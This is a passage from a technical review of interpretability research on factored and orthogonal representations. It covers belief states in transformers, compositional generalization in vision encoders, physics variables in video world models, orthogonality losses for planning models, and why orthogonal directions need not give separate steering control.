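In the first row, the numbers 0.8 and 0.3 are enough to recover all four probabilities by multiplication. Shai and colleagues call such a joint state a product state. The second and third rows have the same factored form but support different predictions. If we learn that A is true, B is certain in the second row but still has a probability of 0.5 in the third. A factored representation loses the correlation between A and B in the second row.

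### When beliefs stay separate

Whether a factored representation is good enough depends on how new observations change the beliefs. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes at each step and emits a token. Each token x has a matrix T^(x), whose entries are the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another. After token x, the belief η (a row vector) becomes ηT^(x) divided by the sum of its entries.

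Shai and colleagues define factors as conditionally independent if every one of these matrices is a tensor product of smaller matrices, one for each factor:

T^(x) = T₁^(x) ⊗ T₂^(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N^(x).

The tensor product of two matrices contains every product of an entry of the first with an entry of the second. It obeys the rule

(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = (η₁T₁) ⊗ (η₂T₂),

so a product state stays a product state after every token. Each factor's belief can then be updated on its own, and the factored representation loses nothing.

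Their smallest example has two factors with two states each. At every step each factor emits a sub-token, 0 or 1, but the observer sees only a letter that stands for the pair: A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11. A factor emits 0 only when it moves from its second state to its first. If each move has probability ½, the first state has probability 1/(n + 1) after n ones since the last 0. Suppose the letters are A, D, B. The first factor has emitted 0, 1, 0, so it is certainly in its first state. The second has emitted 0, 1, 1, so it is in its first state with probability 1/3. Neither calculation uses the other factor's sub-tokens.

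### Five factors hidden in 433 tokens

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues generated sequences from five factors. Three were copies of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three sub-tokens. The other two were copies of Bloch Walk, which has four sub-tokens. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can produce Bloch Walk. A belief about it is a point in a disc, so it has two free numbers, as a belief about Mess3 does. Each combination of the five sub-tokens had its own integer, which gave 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one to mark the start of a sequence. The network received only these integers, with no indication that each one stood for a combination.

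Each of the five factors has a three-dimensional latent space, so a joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored one needs 5 × (3 − 1) = 10.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token, then counted how many principal components (orthogonal directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them) were needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance after the last layer. The joint representation would need 135 components and the factored one 10. The count was about 100 before training, dropped below 10 early in training, and later settled at 11.

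This network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation. A wider network with 480 dimensions is the better test, and it also ended up close to the factored prediction. Using sequences of 33 or 101 tokens instead of 8 made no important difference.

Linear regression could recover the belief about each factor from the activations. This alone doesn't favour either representation, because each factor's belief is a sum of joint probabilities and so is also linear in the joint state.

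To find each factor's subspace, Shai and colleagues varied its sub-tokens while keeping the other four sequences fixed, then took the principal components of the resulting changes. The five subspaces needed 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when counted together. They treat this near-match as a sign of orthogonality, but it shows only that the subspaces share few directions. For example, two lines at 45 degrees also need one dimension each and two together, even though they are not orthogonal.

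A second measure, which does test for right angles, averages the squared cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces. It is 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. Training markedly reduced this overlap for all ten pairs of factors, but only for the first two principal components of each factor, the number of dimensions the theory predicts. Two unrelated planes in 120 dimensions would have an average overlap of about 0.02, so the evidence is the drop from the much larger overlap in the untrained network rather than the low value itself.

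### How much the softmax explains

The output format could account for part of this result. When the factors are independent, a token's probability is the product of its five sub-tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The logits are log probabilities up to a constant, and they are linear functions of the final activation (after normalization). Each Mess3 factor contributes at most two dimensions to the logits and each Bloch Walk factor at most three, so up to 12 in total. A final activation that varies in 12 dimensions can therefore give perfect predictions, with a separate group of dimensions for each factor.

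Near the output, the softmax favours sums with one term per factor, whatever the network does in earlier layers. This also fits the finding that the Bloch Walk factors spread over up to four dimensions rather than two, which the theory of beliefs doesn't predict.

This explanation applies less well to the embedding matrix, which holds the network's vectors for its input tokens. After training, the matrix had only about 12 non-negligible singular values, so the vectors for all 433 tokens lay close to a subspace of about 12 dimensions. Different principal components grouped the tokens by the sub-tokens of different factors. The untrained matrix had no such structure. The network had thus learned the tokens' hidden code and separated the factors before the first layer.

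### Dependent factors and noisy tokens

Conditional independence is weaker than independence. In another experiment, the five factors formed a chain in which each factor's sub-token determined the next factor's transition probabilities. The factors' states were therefore correlated across sequences. But the observed token reveals every sub-token, so an observer always knows which transition probabilities apply and can still update each belief separately. Formally, the matrices remain tensor products. The number of components again fell to about 10. Shai and colleagues note that hierarchies in which some factors depend on others without loops also satisfy conditional independence.

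Noise, by contrast, breaks conditional independence. Suppose that two binary variables are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that a token shows both values, but half of the time noise replaces it with one of the four possible tokens at random. After the token 11, the combination 11 has probability 0.625 and each of the others has 0.125. Each variable is 1 with probability 0.75, so if the two were independent, the combination 11 would have probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. They are correlated because noise affects both parts of a token or neither.

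Shai and colleagues added such noise to the sequences from the five independent factors, at rates of up to 50 per cent. A factored representation then loses some accuracy. At every noise level, the number of components still fell to about 10 within a few hundred training steps. It stayed near 10 at noise rates of up to 5 per cent. At higher rates, the network gradually used more dimensions and its predictions improved.

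They conclude that transformers have an inductive bias (a built-in tendency) towards factored representations, even where a representation with more dimensions would be more accurate, and call this the factored world hypothesis. A simpler explanation also fits the order of learning. Gradient descent often learns the largest regularities in the data first, as Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed for simple linear networks. In these sequences, a factor's own history is probably much more informative about its next sub-token than the correlations that noise creates. Data in which the correlations between factors were the largest regularity would separate the two explanations, but none of the experiments used such data.

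The tendency is weaker in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time with a fixed-size memory. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions needed 10 components, but one with 64 dimensions needed about 16. Even a network with 256 dimensions, enough for the joint representation, was closer to the factored prediction.

### Beliefs about interacting agents

Factors in a chain influence each other in only one direction. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to agents that respond to each other. Each agent is a simple automaton that receives a symbol, emits another and updates its internal state at random according to fixed probabilities.

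The two agents' states influence each other only through the symbols they exchange. An observer who sees all of these symbols can update the belief about each agent separately. The matrix for each pair of symbols is again a tensor product, with one part for each agent, provided the second agent's part also tracks that agent's latest symbol. If the observer's beliefs about the two agents are independent at the start, they stay independent.

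The paper also proves that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as a pair of agents in feedback. But the agents could need very large internal states, and the factored form saves dimensions only if those states are small. A process may also have several such descriptions, and it is an open question which of them a transformer would learn.

In the first experiment, a transformer learned to predict the exchange between two agents, one of them based on Mess3. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.992.

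The researchers then tested whether the network uses these beliefs. In what they call belief patching, they took the belief about one agent from a different sequence and wrote it into that agent's subspace. The correct prediction then combines the new belief about that agent with the old belief about the other, so the test detects side effects on the other agent as well as failures to change the target. Patching closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the unpatched prediction and the correct one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. Partial patches produced intermediate predictions.

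This comes much closer to testing separable control than dimension counts or probes do. But Ehrlich and colleagues report that patching did not work effectively for every process they tried, so a readable, factored belief does not guarantee control, even in a network this small.

The savings grow quickly with the number of agents. In one experiment, N agents based on Mess3 passed symbols around a circle, as in the game of telephone. The belief about each agent has eight free numbers.

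| Agents | Factored dimensions | Joint dimensions | Components for 95% of the joint belief's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 728 | 19 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 | 52 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 | 124 |

The last column is the fairer comparison because most of the joint dimensions carry very little variance. The trained networks needed the same number of components as the factored beliefs, to within one. With five agents, the joint beliefs needed about 11 times as many components.

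Hiding part of the exchange removes the advantage. In a different pair of agents, the ideal belief had 8 dimensions when the network received both agents' symbols and about 22 when it received only one agent's. With only one agent's symbols, an observer has to guess what one agent told the other, and this correlates the beliefs about the two. In all ten comparisons, networks with hidden symbols used more dimensions than networks that received all the symbols, an average of 27 against 16. The networks that received all the symbols still used about twice the 8 dimensions they needed.

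The result about hidden symbols matters for language models because ordinary text rarely includes every interaction between the people and events it describes. As a result, conditional independence may hold only approximately.

### An argument from unseen combinations

The economy argument assumes a need to save dimensions, which a wide network may not have. Another argument is based on generalization. A vision model may have seen many cats on people's laps but never a person on top of a cat, and we would still like it to recognize both the person and the cat in a picture of that. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what structure a model's vectors must have if it can do this reliably.

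Their proof concerns k concepts with two values each, such as red or blue and square or round. A fixed encoder turns an image of each of the 2ᵏ combinations into a vector. The proof has five premises:

- A linear classifier reads each concept from the vector.
- Gradient descent trains the classifiers with the usual cross-entropy loss. On data that a linear classifier can separate, this is known to converge to the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, the one with the widest gap between the two classes.
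- The training set is either any collection of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations or one central combination together with the k combinations that differ from it in exactly one concept. With six concepts, this means 33 or 7 of the 64 combinations.
- The trained classifiers are correct on all 2ᵏ combinations (transferability).
- Classifiers trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities (stability).

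The conclusion is that the vector for a combination is a sum with one term for each concept,

z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k,

where the term uᵢ depends only on the value of concept i. Moreover, the change in u₁ when the first concept changes its value is orthogonal to the corresponding change in u₂, and likewise for every other pair.

Uselis and colleagues write out the proof for the smaller training sets. The set centred on the red square contains only one blue example, the blue square, which must therefore lie exactly at the edge of the gap between the classes, where the classifier's score is +1 or −1 by convention. Every combination is the only one of its colour in some permitted set, and stability makes the classifier the same for all sets. Every combination therefore has a colour score of exactly +1 or −1, regardless of its shape.

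The weight vector w of a maximum-margin classifier is parallel to the shortest segment between the two classes. For the set centred on the red square, this segment runs from the blue square to a weighted average of the red examples. For the set centred on the blue square, it runs from a weighted average of the blue examples to the red square. Because the classifier is the same for both sets, the two segments have the same displacement. If the first average gives weight λ to an example with a different shape, the shape score changes by 2λ along the first segment. If the second average gives weight γ to such an example, the score changes by 2γ in the opposite direction along the second segment. These changes must be equal, so λ = −γ. Since weights cannot be negative, both are zero.

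The shortest segment therefore joins the red square and the blue square themselves. The same holds for any other pair that differs only in colour, so a change of colour always adds or subtracts the same vector, 2w/‖w‖², which gives the sum. A change of shape leaves the colour score unchanged, so it is orthogonal to w.

This proof gives a reason to prefer a particular inner product, which the discussion of inner products did not. The margin is an ordinary distance in the coordinates in which gradient descent trains the classifiers, so the right angles hold under the ordinary dot product in those coordinates.

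Conversely, if the vectors are sums with orthogonal changes, every permitted training set leads to the same correct classifiers. The larger sets have more than half of the combinations because the combinations form 2ᵏ⁻¹ pairs that differ only in colour. Any set of more than 2ᵏ⁻¹ combinations must contain both members of at least one pair, which is enough to determine the direction for colour.

### Where the proof gets its strength

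Stability does most of the work in this proof. Without it, perfect generalization does not require orthogonality. Suppose that two concepts have the following vectors:

| | Square | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0.3, 1) |
| Blue | (1, 0) | (1.3, 1) |

A change of colour adds (1, 0) and a change of shape adds (0.3, 1), so the cosine between them is 0.29. Whichever three of the four colour and shape combinations are used for training, the maximum-margin classifiers for colour and shape are also correct on the fourth. But the colour classifier is unstable, because it depends on which combination is left out. The title's claim that generalization requires orthogonality is therefore true only under a strict definition of generalization that includes this stability.

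Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealization that may hold only approximately. It also poses a technical difficulty, because on separable data a classifier trained by gradient descent converges in direction while its weights keep growing, so its probabilities drift towards 0 and 1. The proof instead uses the maximum-margin classifier with a fixed scale, and defines equal probabilities in terms of that classifier. The theory assumes that only the classifiers are retrained, whereas in practice a laboratory trains the encoder too, usually once and on a single dataset.

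### Measurements in vision models

Uselis and colleagues measured how far existing encoders are from this ideal. They tested several versions of CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and of DINO, which learns from images alone. The main datasets show objects in systematically varied combinations of concepts. One of them, dSprites, varies shape, orientation, horizontal and vertical position, size and colour.

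They estimated the term for each concept value by averaging the vectors of all images with that value, and checked how well the sums of these terms reproduced the individual vectors. Before the comparison, they whitened the vectors and kept only the directions that the classifiers used. The sums explained roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for the random baseline, so the vectors do have additive structure, but it accounts for only part of their variance.

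In the trained encoders, the changes associated with different concepts were only approximately orthogonal, with an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a randomly initialized encoder. Changes within the same concept had an average cosine of about 0.53 to 0.55. The random encoder also had more similar directions within concepts than between them, so the evidence that training had an effect is the lower cosine between different concepts.

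To connect geometry with generalization, the researchers trained classifiers on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on others. Encoders whose vectors were closer to a sum also classified unseen combinations more accurately. This held on three datasets and for a wide range of training set sizes. The correlation supports the theory, but it is a correlation across different encoders, and a third factor may improve both measures. An experiment that changed only the geometry of one encoder would be more convincing.

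### Fractured representations

The experiments on beliefs are limited to small transformers, artificial sequences and factors that the researchers knew in advance. They needed this knowledge for the analysis as well as the data, since they could not vary one factor or patch one belief without knowing what the factors were. Ehrlich and colleagues add that counting principal components misses features in superposition, and a large language model probably has many of these. The measurements in vision models cover much larger networks, but they also use a list of concepts fixed in advance.

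*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network can perform well even if its representations are badly organized. The researchers compared pairs of small networks that draw the same image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so the activity of each neuron can also be displayed as an image. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture.

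The networks produced nearly identical outputs from different internal representations. In the evolved network that generated a picture of a skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. The network also represented the left-right symmetry of the face. In the network trained by gradient descent, changing a single weight tended to distort several parts of the picture at once, and the symmetry of the output did not come from a shared representation of the two halves.

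Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network constructs one regularity several times in separate pieces, and entangled because variables that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it harms generalization, creativity and further learning, but their direct evidence comes from a handful of pictures.

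The contrast with the results on factored beliefs has several possible explanations, including the training data. When a network learns a single picture, its training includes no examples of the mouth moving while the eyes stay still, so nothing identifies the mouth as a separate variable. The five factors of Shai and colleagues varied in every combination. Unlike their counterparts, the evolved networks also started small, grew over time and passed through many earlier pictures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of gradient descent.

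Another difference is that Kumar and colleagues examined single neurons and weights, while Shai and colleagues examined subspaces. If a network stores two variables along orthogonal directions that are not aligned with its neurons, most neurons will respond to both variables, and the representation will look entangled when neurons are examined one at a time. Intervening along one of those directions could still change one variable alone. But this misalignment cannot explain fracturing, because no change of coordinates turns separate constructions of a face's left and right halves into a shared one.

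If the training data mainly explain the difference, the same model could contain both kinds of representation. It would separate variables that vary independently in its data, such as a text's language and topic, and entangle those that nearly always occur together.

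## Motion and action variables in world models

Video offers a less artificial test of whether networks separate independent variables. Training doesn't specify which variables a video model should track, but physics suggests candidates, such as an object's speed and direction. A physics engine, the software that moves objects in a video game, stores an object's velocity as a few numbers and reuses them in every calculation. If a video model works similarly, its activations should contain a compact component for motion that different tasks share.

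In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for such a component in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of transformers that learn by filling in hidden parts of videos. VideoMAE-v2 reconstructs the missing pixels, while V-JEPA 2 predicts the vectors that an encoder network assigns to the missing parts.

### Speed and direction at different depths

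The researchers rendered 392 short videos of a single rolling ball, one for every combination of eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. They also used IntPhys, a collection of matched videos in which objects either behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanishing or changing shape. At every layer, they averaged the activations over the whole video and trained linear probes on the averages.

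Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth in V-JEPA 2, probes distinguishing possible from impossible videos improved from chance to between 85 and 95 per cent accuracy. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar transition, but the smaller ones did not show it reliably.

Velocity can be described by speed and direction or by its horizontal and vertical parts. Joseph and colleagues conclude that speed and direction fit the models better. If a network calculated speed from the horizontal and vertical parts, speed should not become readable before either part. Speed does become readable first, which is good evidence that it has its own representation. The evidence is weaker for direction, because the horizontal part also depends on direction and would become readable at the same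 depth whichever description the network used.

Early layers contain information about direction, but it is tied to particular regions of the image. A probe trained on one half of the frame works on the other half only from about a third of the way through the network. The transition is therefore partly a change in how the network stores direction, from many local signals to one that is valid across the frame.

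### Two tasks without a shared component

A physics engine would use an object's direction of motion to judge whether its path is possible, so the subspaces for these two variables should overlap. To find each subspace, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed the directions it used from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy was close to chance. The weight vectors of all these probes span the subspace.

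In the smallest V-JEPA 2 model, where d is 1,024, the average angle between the subspaces for motion and for possibility was mostly between 69 and 83 degrees, as expected by chance. At layer 8, the direction subspace had 136 dimensions, so it should contain 13.3 per cent (136/1,024) of the squared length of a random vector. It contained 12.9 per cent of the possibility subspace. In the last four layers, the angle for direction fell to about 52 degrees, but only because the direction subspace there had 400 dimensions.

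Such near-orthogonality could arise by default, but it still counts against the physics-engine view. That view predicts more overlap than chance, because the network should use the same representation of a variable for both tasks that need it.

However, the test can detect only one kind of reuse. A ball that vanishes is impossible whether it was moving left or right, so direction alone does not help a linear probe recognize impossible videos. A network could compare the observed direction with the expected one and write the result into a new subspace. That subspace would be orthogonal to the one for direction, even though the network used one variable to compute the other.

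Joseph and colleagues provide more direct evidence by blocking attention in the layers where direction becomes readable. They blocked it between patches close together in space or time, then measured how well probes still worked. They included ImageNet classification as a control because it does not involve motion.

| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
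| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and within 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Joseph and colleagues infer that judging possibility and decoding direction depend on the same local attention heads. But blocking attention over three time steps reduces the accuracy of the possibility judgement almost to chance, while direction stays largely readable. The combined block makes direction almost unreadable, yet the judgement stays well above chance. The judgement therefore does not simply depend on the direction signal that the probe reads.

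### One variable or dozens of dimensions

Using the same repeated probing, Joseph and colleagues found that direction occupied roughly 40 to 50 dimensions a third of the way through the model and up to 80 near the output. They then tried to change the represented direction by setting the readings of some of the probes to the values for a 90-degree target, and checked the result with a separate probe trained on other videos. Without steering, this probe's readings were 82.9 degrees from the target on average. Steering with one to five probes left an error above 50 degrees, and steering with 20 reduced it to 11.9 degrees.

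They conclude that the models represent direction in a distributed way and not as a compact state variable. Direction is spread out, in that many neurons respond to it, their preferred directions cover the full circle, and in the middle layers it can often be read from a single patch. But direction could still be a single variable that many probes can read, and changing it might require only a few dimensions.

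Repeated probing can find two directions for a variable that a network stores along only one. As a toy example, suppose a network stores a variable x along the first axis, and an unrelated quantity n affects both axes equally, so that the activation is (x + n, n). The best probe for x subtracts the second entry from the first, which gives it the direction (1, −1). Removing this direction leaves (x/2 + n, x/2 + n), from which a second probe with direction (1, 1) can still partly read x.

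The example also reproduces the steering result. Adding (1, −1) raises the first probe's reading by 2, but a part of the network that uses only the first entry receives half of the intended change. Raising both probes' readings by 2 requires adding (2, 0), which lies along the axis where the network stores x. Using more probes improves the steering because together they recover this direction.

A simpler intervention would distinguish the two explanations. It would take the activation for a video of a ball moving at 0 degrees, subtract the average activation for 0 degrees and add the average for 90 degrees. Any accurate linear probe should then read close to 90 degrees, because a linear probe's average reading equals its reading of the average activation. Each starting direction would need a different vector, but the ball moves in only eight directions, so these vectors would span at most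 seven dimensions, however many probes can read direction. Joseph and colleagues do not report such a test. They did find that changing a two-dimensional circular component in the MLP layers was not enough, but those layers supply only part of the residual stream.

The sawtooth rise and fall in accuracy across successive probes also fits redundancy. Joseph and colleagues attribute it to repeated pairs of components for the sine and cosine of the angle. These pairs look more like several noisy copies of one angle than dozens of separate variables.

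Whichever explanation is right, the experiment does not establish separable control. It measures success with a probe at the layer where it intervenes, not with the model's later predictions. The method also replaces up to 40 dimensions of the activation with values that depend only on the target direction. Any information about speed or position in those dimensions would be lost, and the reported errors cover only direction.

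Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, reports that a single vector can reverse whether a video is classified as possible in a smaller VideoMAE model. However, a linear probe makes this classification, and the vector consists of the probe's own weights, so adding enough of it must change the probe's output whether or not the model uses that direction. The probe was also only 70 per cent accurate.

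In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) measured behaviour instead. They connected V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the encoder, to a language model and trained it to answer questions about videos. They then estimated eight directions in the encoder's feature space along which features change when a video plays at double speed, and removed them. Accuracy on new combinations of speeds fell from 98.9 to 65.7 per cent, where chance is 33.3 per cent, while accuracy on new combinations of directions stayed at 98.5 per cent. Removing a random subspace with about as much of the features' energy left speed accuracy at 97.2 per cent.

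Removing speed does not disturb motion direction, so speed passes one part of the test for separate control. Setting speed to a chosen value would be a stronger test. By contrast, removing the eight directions associated with mirroring a video reduced accuracy on motion direction only to 97.6 per cent. This fits redundant coding, but those eight directions also carried much less energy than the speed directions (3 against 17 per cent). The language model might also infer motion direction from objects' positions at successive times, which this intervention leaves intact.

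### Orthogonality as a training objective

An extra term in the training loss might separate variables where ordinary training does not do so reliably. Three groups tried this in 2026 with world models for planning. Such a model encodes an observation as a vector z, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from z and an action. A planner uses the model to simulate many sequences of actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. All three methods use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts latent states rather than pixels. A JEPA can reduce its prediction error to zero by giving every observation the same vector, so it needs a safeguard against this collapse.

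Cui, Heng and Ouyang (2026), in *Orthogonal JEPA*, divide the latent state into K components, Bₖᵀz, and train a separate branch of the network to predict each one. The matrices Bₖ are learned, and a loss term pushes their columns towards right angles:

L_orth = Σₖ‖BₖᵀBₖ − I‖² + Σ_{i<j}‖BᵢᵀBⱼ‖².

The first sum is zero when the directions within each component are orthogonal and have length 1. The second is zero when different components are orthogonal to each other. Additional terms keep every component active and prevent collapse.

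Compared with a standard JEPA, this raised the average planning score on each of three simulated control tasks: from 4.9 to 45.1 for a walking robot, from −11.2 to −8.5 for a running robot, and from 18.1 to 30.6 for balancing a pendulum. The models received the simulator's state variables as input, not video. Gains on other kinds of data were mostly smaller. For example, the mean score for forecasting patients' clinical events rose from 0.711 to 0.718.

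Cui and colleagues caution that orthogonality does not by itself imply statistical independence, causal modularity or components with a clear meaning. For example, if the latent state is (position, velocity), the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 give an orthogonality loss of zero, just as the original axes do, but both components mix position with velocity. The experiments compare the full method with a standard JEPA, so the gains could also come from the separate branches or the terms that keep components active.

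Dividing the latent state may make some variables harder to read. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) applies its safeguard against collapse separately in several subspaces. It matched or outperformed LeWM, a JEPA world model trained directly on pixels, on most readouts of physical variables, but was slightly worse when a linear probe read a block's angle. The paper suggests that the division scatters the angle's structure across subspaces.

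### Separating what the agent controls

The two other methods specify what each component should contain. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) extends LeWM by splitting its 192-dimensional latent state into a controllable part of 128 dimensions and an uncontrollable part of 64. One predictor uses the action and the controllable part, and another uses only the uncontrollable part. A separate network is trained to recover the action from two successive controllable parts, which encourages the encoder to put the action's effects there. Another is trained to recover the action from the uncontrollable parts, while the encoder is trained to make it fail. The two parts are orthogonal without an orthogonality loss because they use different coordinates.

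The goal is to ignore distractors, here coloured rectangles that move along the edges of the image. The table compares success rates with LeWM and with SMWM, a model that also learns to recover actions but does not split the latent state. Reacher uses a simulated arm, and in PushT the agent pushes a block.

| Task | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, no distractors | 86% | 66% | 61% |
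| Reacher, 2 distractors | 7% | 10% | 48% |
| PushT, no distractors | 96% | 83% | 78% |
| PushT, 2 distractors | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| PushT, 64 distractors | not tested | 27% | 57% |

The split is most useful when there are many distractors or the agent is hard to see, as with the thin arm in Reacher. On PushT with two distractors, SMWM does as well as CF-JEPA without the split. This comparison does not show the effect of the split alone, because SMWM also lacks LeWM's safeguard against collapse, which CF-JEPA keeps.

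Splitting the representation does harm when there is nothing to separate. Byrd and colleagues suggest that in PushT without distractors, the safeguard against collapse fills the uncontrollable part with information that the planner needs. Supporting this, probes recover the block's position and angle more accurately from the controllable part when the model is trained with distractors than when it is trained without them.

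They trained a decoder to reconstruct images of the Reacher task from each part. It recovered the arm from the controllable part but only a blur from the uncontrollable part. The test images contained no distractors, so this result shows where the model stores the arm, but not whether the controllable part excludes the rectangles. The method also assumes that the uncontrollable part of the scene never affects the controllable part. Byrd and colleagues note that a person working next to a robot would violate this assumption.

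In *DWM*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) address cases where both influences act on the same object. A block on a tilted table moves partly because the agent pushes it and partly because of gravity. DWM divides the predicted next latent state ẑ into two terms:

ẑ = ẑ_world + ẑ_action.

During training, an extra output layer produces ẑ_world, and ẑ_action is the remainder of the full prediction ẑ. One loss term swaps in actions from other examples and trains ẑ_world to keep the same direction when the history is the same, but to differ in direction between histories. Another, |cos(ẑ_world, ẑ_action)|, pushes ẑ_world and ẑ_action towards a right angle. The planner uses only ẑ, so the extra layer is not needed after training.

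DWM planned more successfully than LeWM on versions of three tasks with added gravity or drift, with success rates of 44 against 32 per cent, 70.7 against 60 per cent and 76.7 against 60 per cent. In the first task, it kept its advantage when the researchers changed the direction and strength of gravity after training (44 against 30 per cent). As intended, ẑ_world changed little when they varied the action, with a variance only 0.2 to 1.1 per cent of the full prediction's.

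Orthogonality contributed little to the planning gain. In the first task, the loss that swaps actions raised success from 32 to 40 per cent by itself, and the orthogonality loss added another 4 points, or two of the 50 pairs of starting positions and goals.

The orthogonality term is also a weak constraint mathematically, because any direction for ẑ_world can satisfy it: if ẑ_world is the projection of ẑ onto that direction, the remainder is orthogonal to it. No loss term compares ẑ_world with what happens when the agent does nothing. If gravity and a push both move the block downwards, their true effects on its position are parallel, and an orthogonal split would misrepresent at least one of them.

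## Why orthogonal directions need not be separate controls

Orthogonality is a property of vectors, but separate control depends on what interventions do, so its definition should not mention vectors. For example, suppose we measure the warmth, length and accuracy of a model's answers. Warmth is a separable control variable if some intervention on the activations can set it to any value in a chosen range while keeping length and accuracy within a chosen tolerance of their previous values.

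Whether a direction counts as a separate control depends on which behaviours are measured, how much change in them is tolerated, and which inputs are tested. A steering vector may leave ten behaviours unchanged but change an eleventh that nobody measured. Separability can also be one-way. The animal vector can make animals more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds, but no fixed vector can change those odds without also changing how likely animals are.

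### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Suppose a network stores two variables along the directions u₁ and u₂, and linear probes with weights f₁ and f₂ read them. The probe with weights f₁ should respond only to the variable stored along u₁.

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions | u₁·u₂ = 0 |
| Independent readouts | f₁·u₂ = 0 and f₂·u₁ = 0 |
| Independent effects within a layer | an edit that changes one probe's reading leaves the other reading unchanged |
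| Independent effects on behaviour | an edit that changes one behaviour leaves the other behaviour unchanged |

Only the last property is separate control as defined above. The others concern a single layer and don't cover how the rest of the network processes the edited activation.

### Independent readouts without right angles

Let u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between them is 0.6, so the angle is about 53 degrees. If the variables have the values a and b, the activation is

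x = au₁ + bu₂ = (a + 0.6b, 0.8b).

Projecting x onto u₁ gives a + 0.6b, which mixes the two variables. But the readouts f₁ = (1, −0.75) and f₂ = (0, 1.25) recover each value exactly:

f₁·x = a + 0.6b − 0.6b = a, and f₂·x = 1.25 × 0.8b = b.

Adding u₁ to the activation raises the reading of a by 1 without changing the reading of b. Directions therefore need not be orthogonal to have independent effects within a layer.

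The readings are noisier than they would be with orthogonal directions. If each entry of the activation has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the error in each reading has standard deviation 1.25σ instead of σ, because f₁ and f₂ both have length 1.25. For two unit vectors at an angle θ, the factor is 1/sin θ, which is 2.0 when cos θ is 0.87 and 7.1 when it is 0.99. The two errors also have a correlation of −0.6, so an overestimate of a tends to come with an underestimate of b.

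The edit must add u₁. Adding the probe weights f₁ instead would raise the reading of a by 1.56 and lower the reading of b by 0.94.

### What later layers do to an edit

Orthogonal directions are not sufficient for separate control. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. Suppose two variables lie along the two axes and the activation is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so rescaling it to unit length gives (0.60, 0.80). Doubling the first variable changes the activation to (6, 4), which has length 7.21 and rescales to (0.83, 0.55). The second variable therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.55 after rescaling, even though the edit changed only the first.

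The effect is smaller when the edit is small compared with the whole activation. If the edit is orthogonal to the activation and s times as long, rescaling multiplies every other component by 1/√(1 + s²), a loss of 0.5 per cent for s = 0.1 and 11 per cent for s = 0.5. The ratios between these components stay the same, but a later step with a fixed threshold may respond differently.

Side effects can also arise in a linear network. Let the scores for two behaviours be r₁·x and r₂·x, with r₁ = (1, −0.5) and r₂ = (0.5, 1), and let the steering vectors be the two axes.

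| Vector added | Change in behaviour 1 | Change in behaviour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +0.5 |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | +1 |
| (1, 1) | +0.5 | +1.5 |

The steering vectors are orthogonal, and so are r₁ and r₂. But each steering vector has a side effect half as large as its intended effect, because the steering vectors do not line up with r₁ and r₂, the directions that determine behaviour. Separate control is still possible, since the vector (0.8, −0.4) raises behaviour 1 by 1 and leaves behaviour 2 unchanged. To find this vector, we need to know how the network responds to steering, which we cannot work out from the angle between the steering vectors.

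### Exact edits in one layer

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) developed a method for steering several traits at once. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation. Their parameterized steering instead moves each activation along the steering vector until its projection reaches a target value, such as the average for examples that show the trait.

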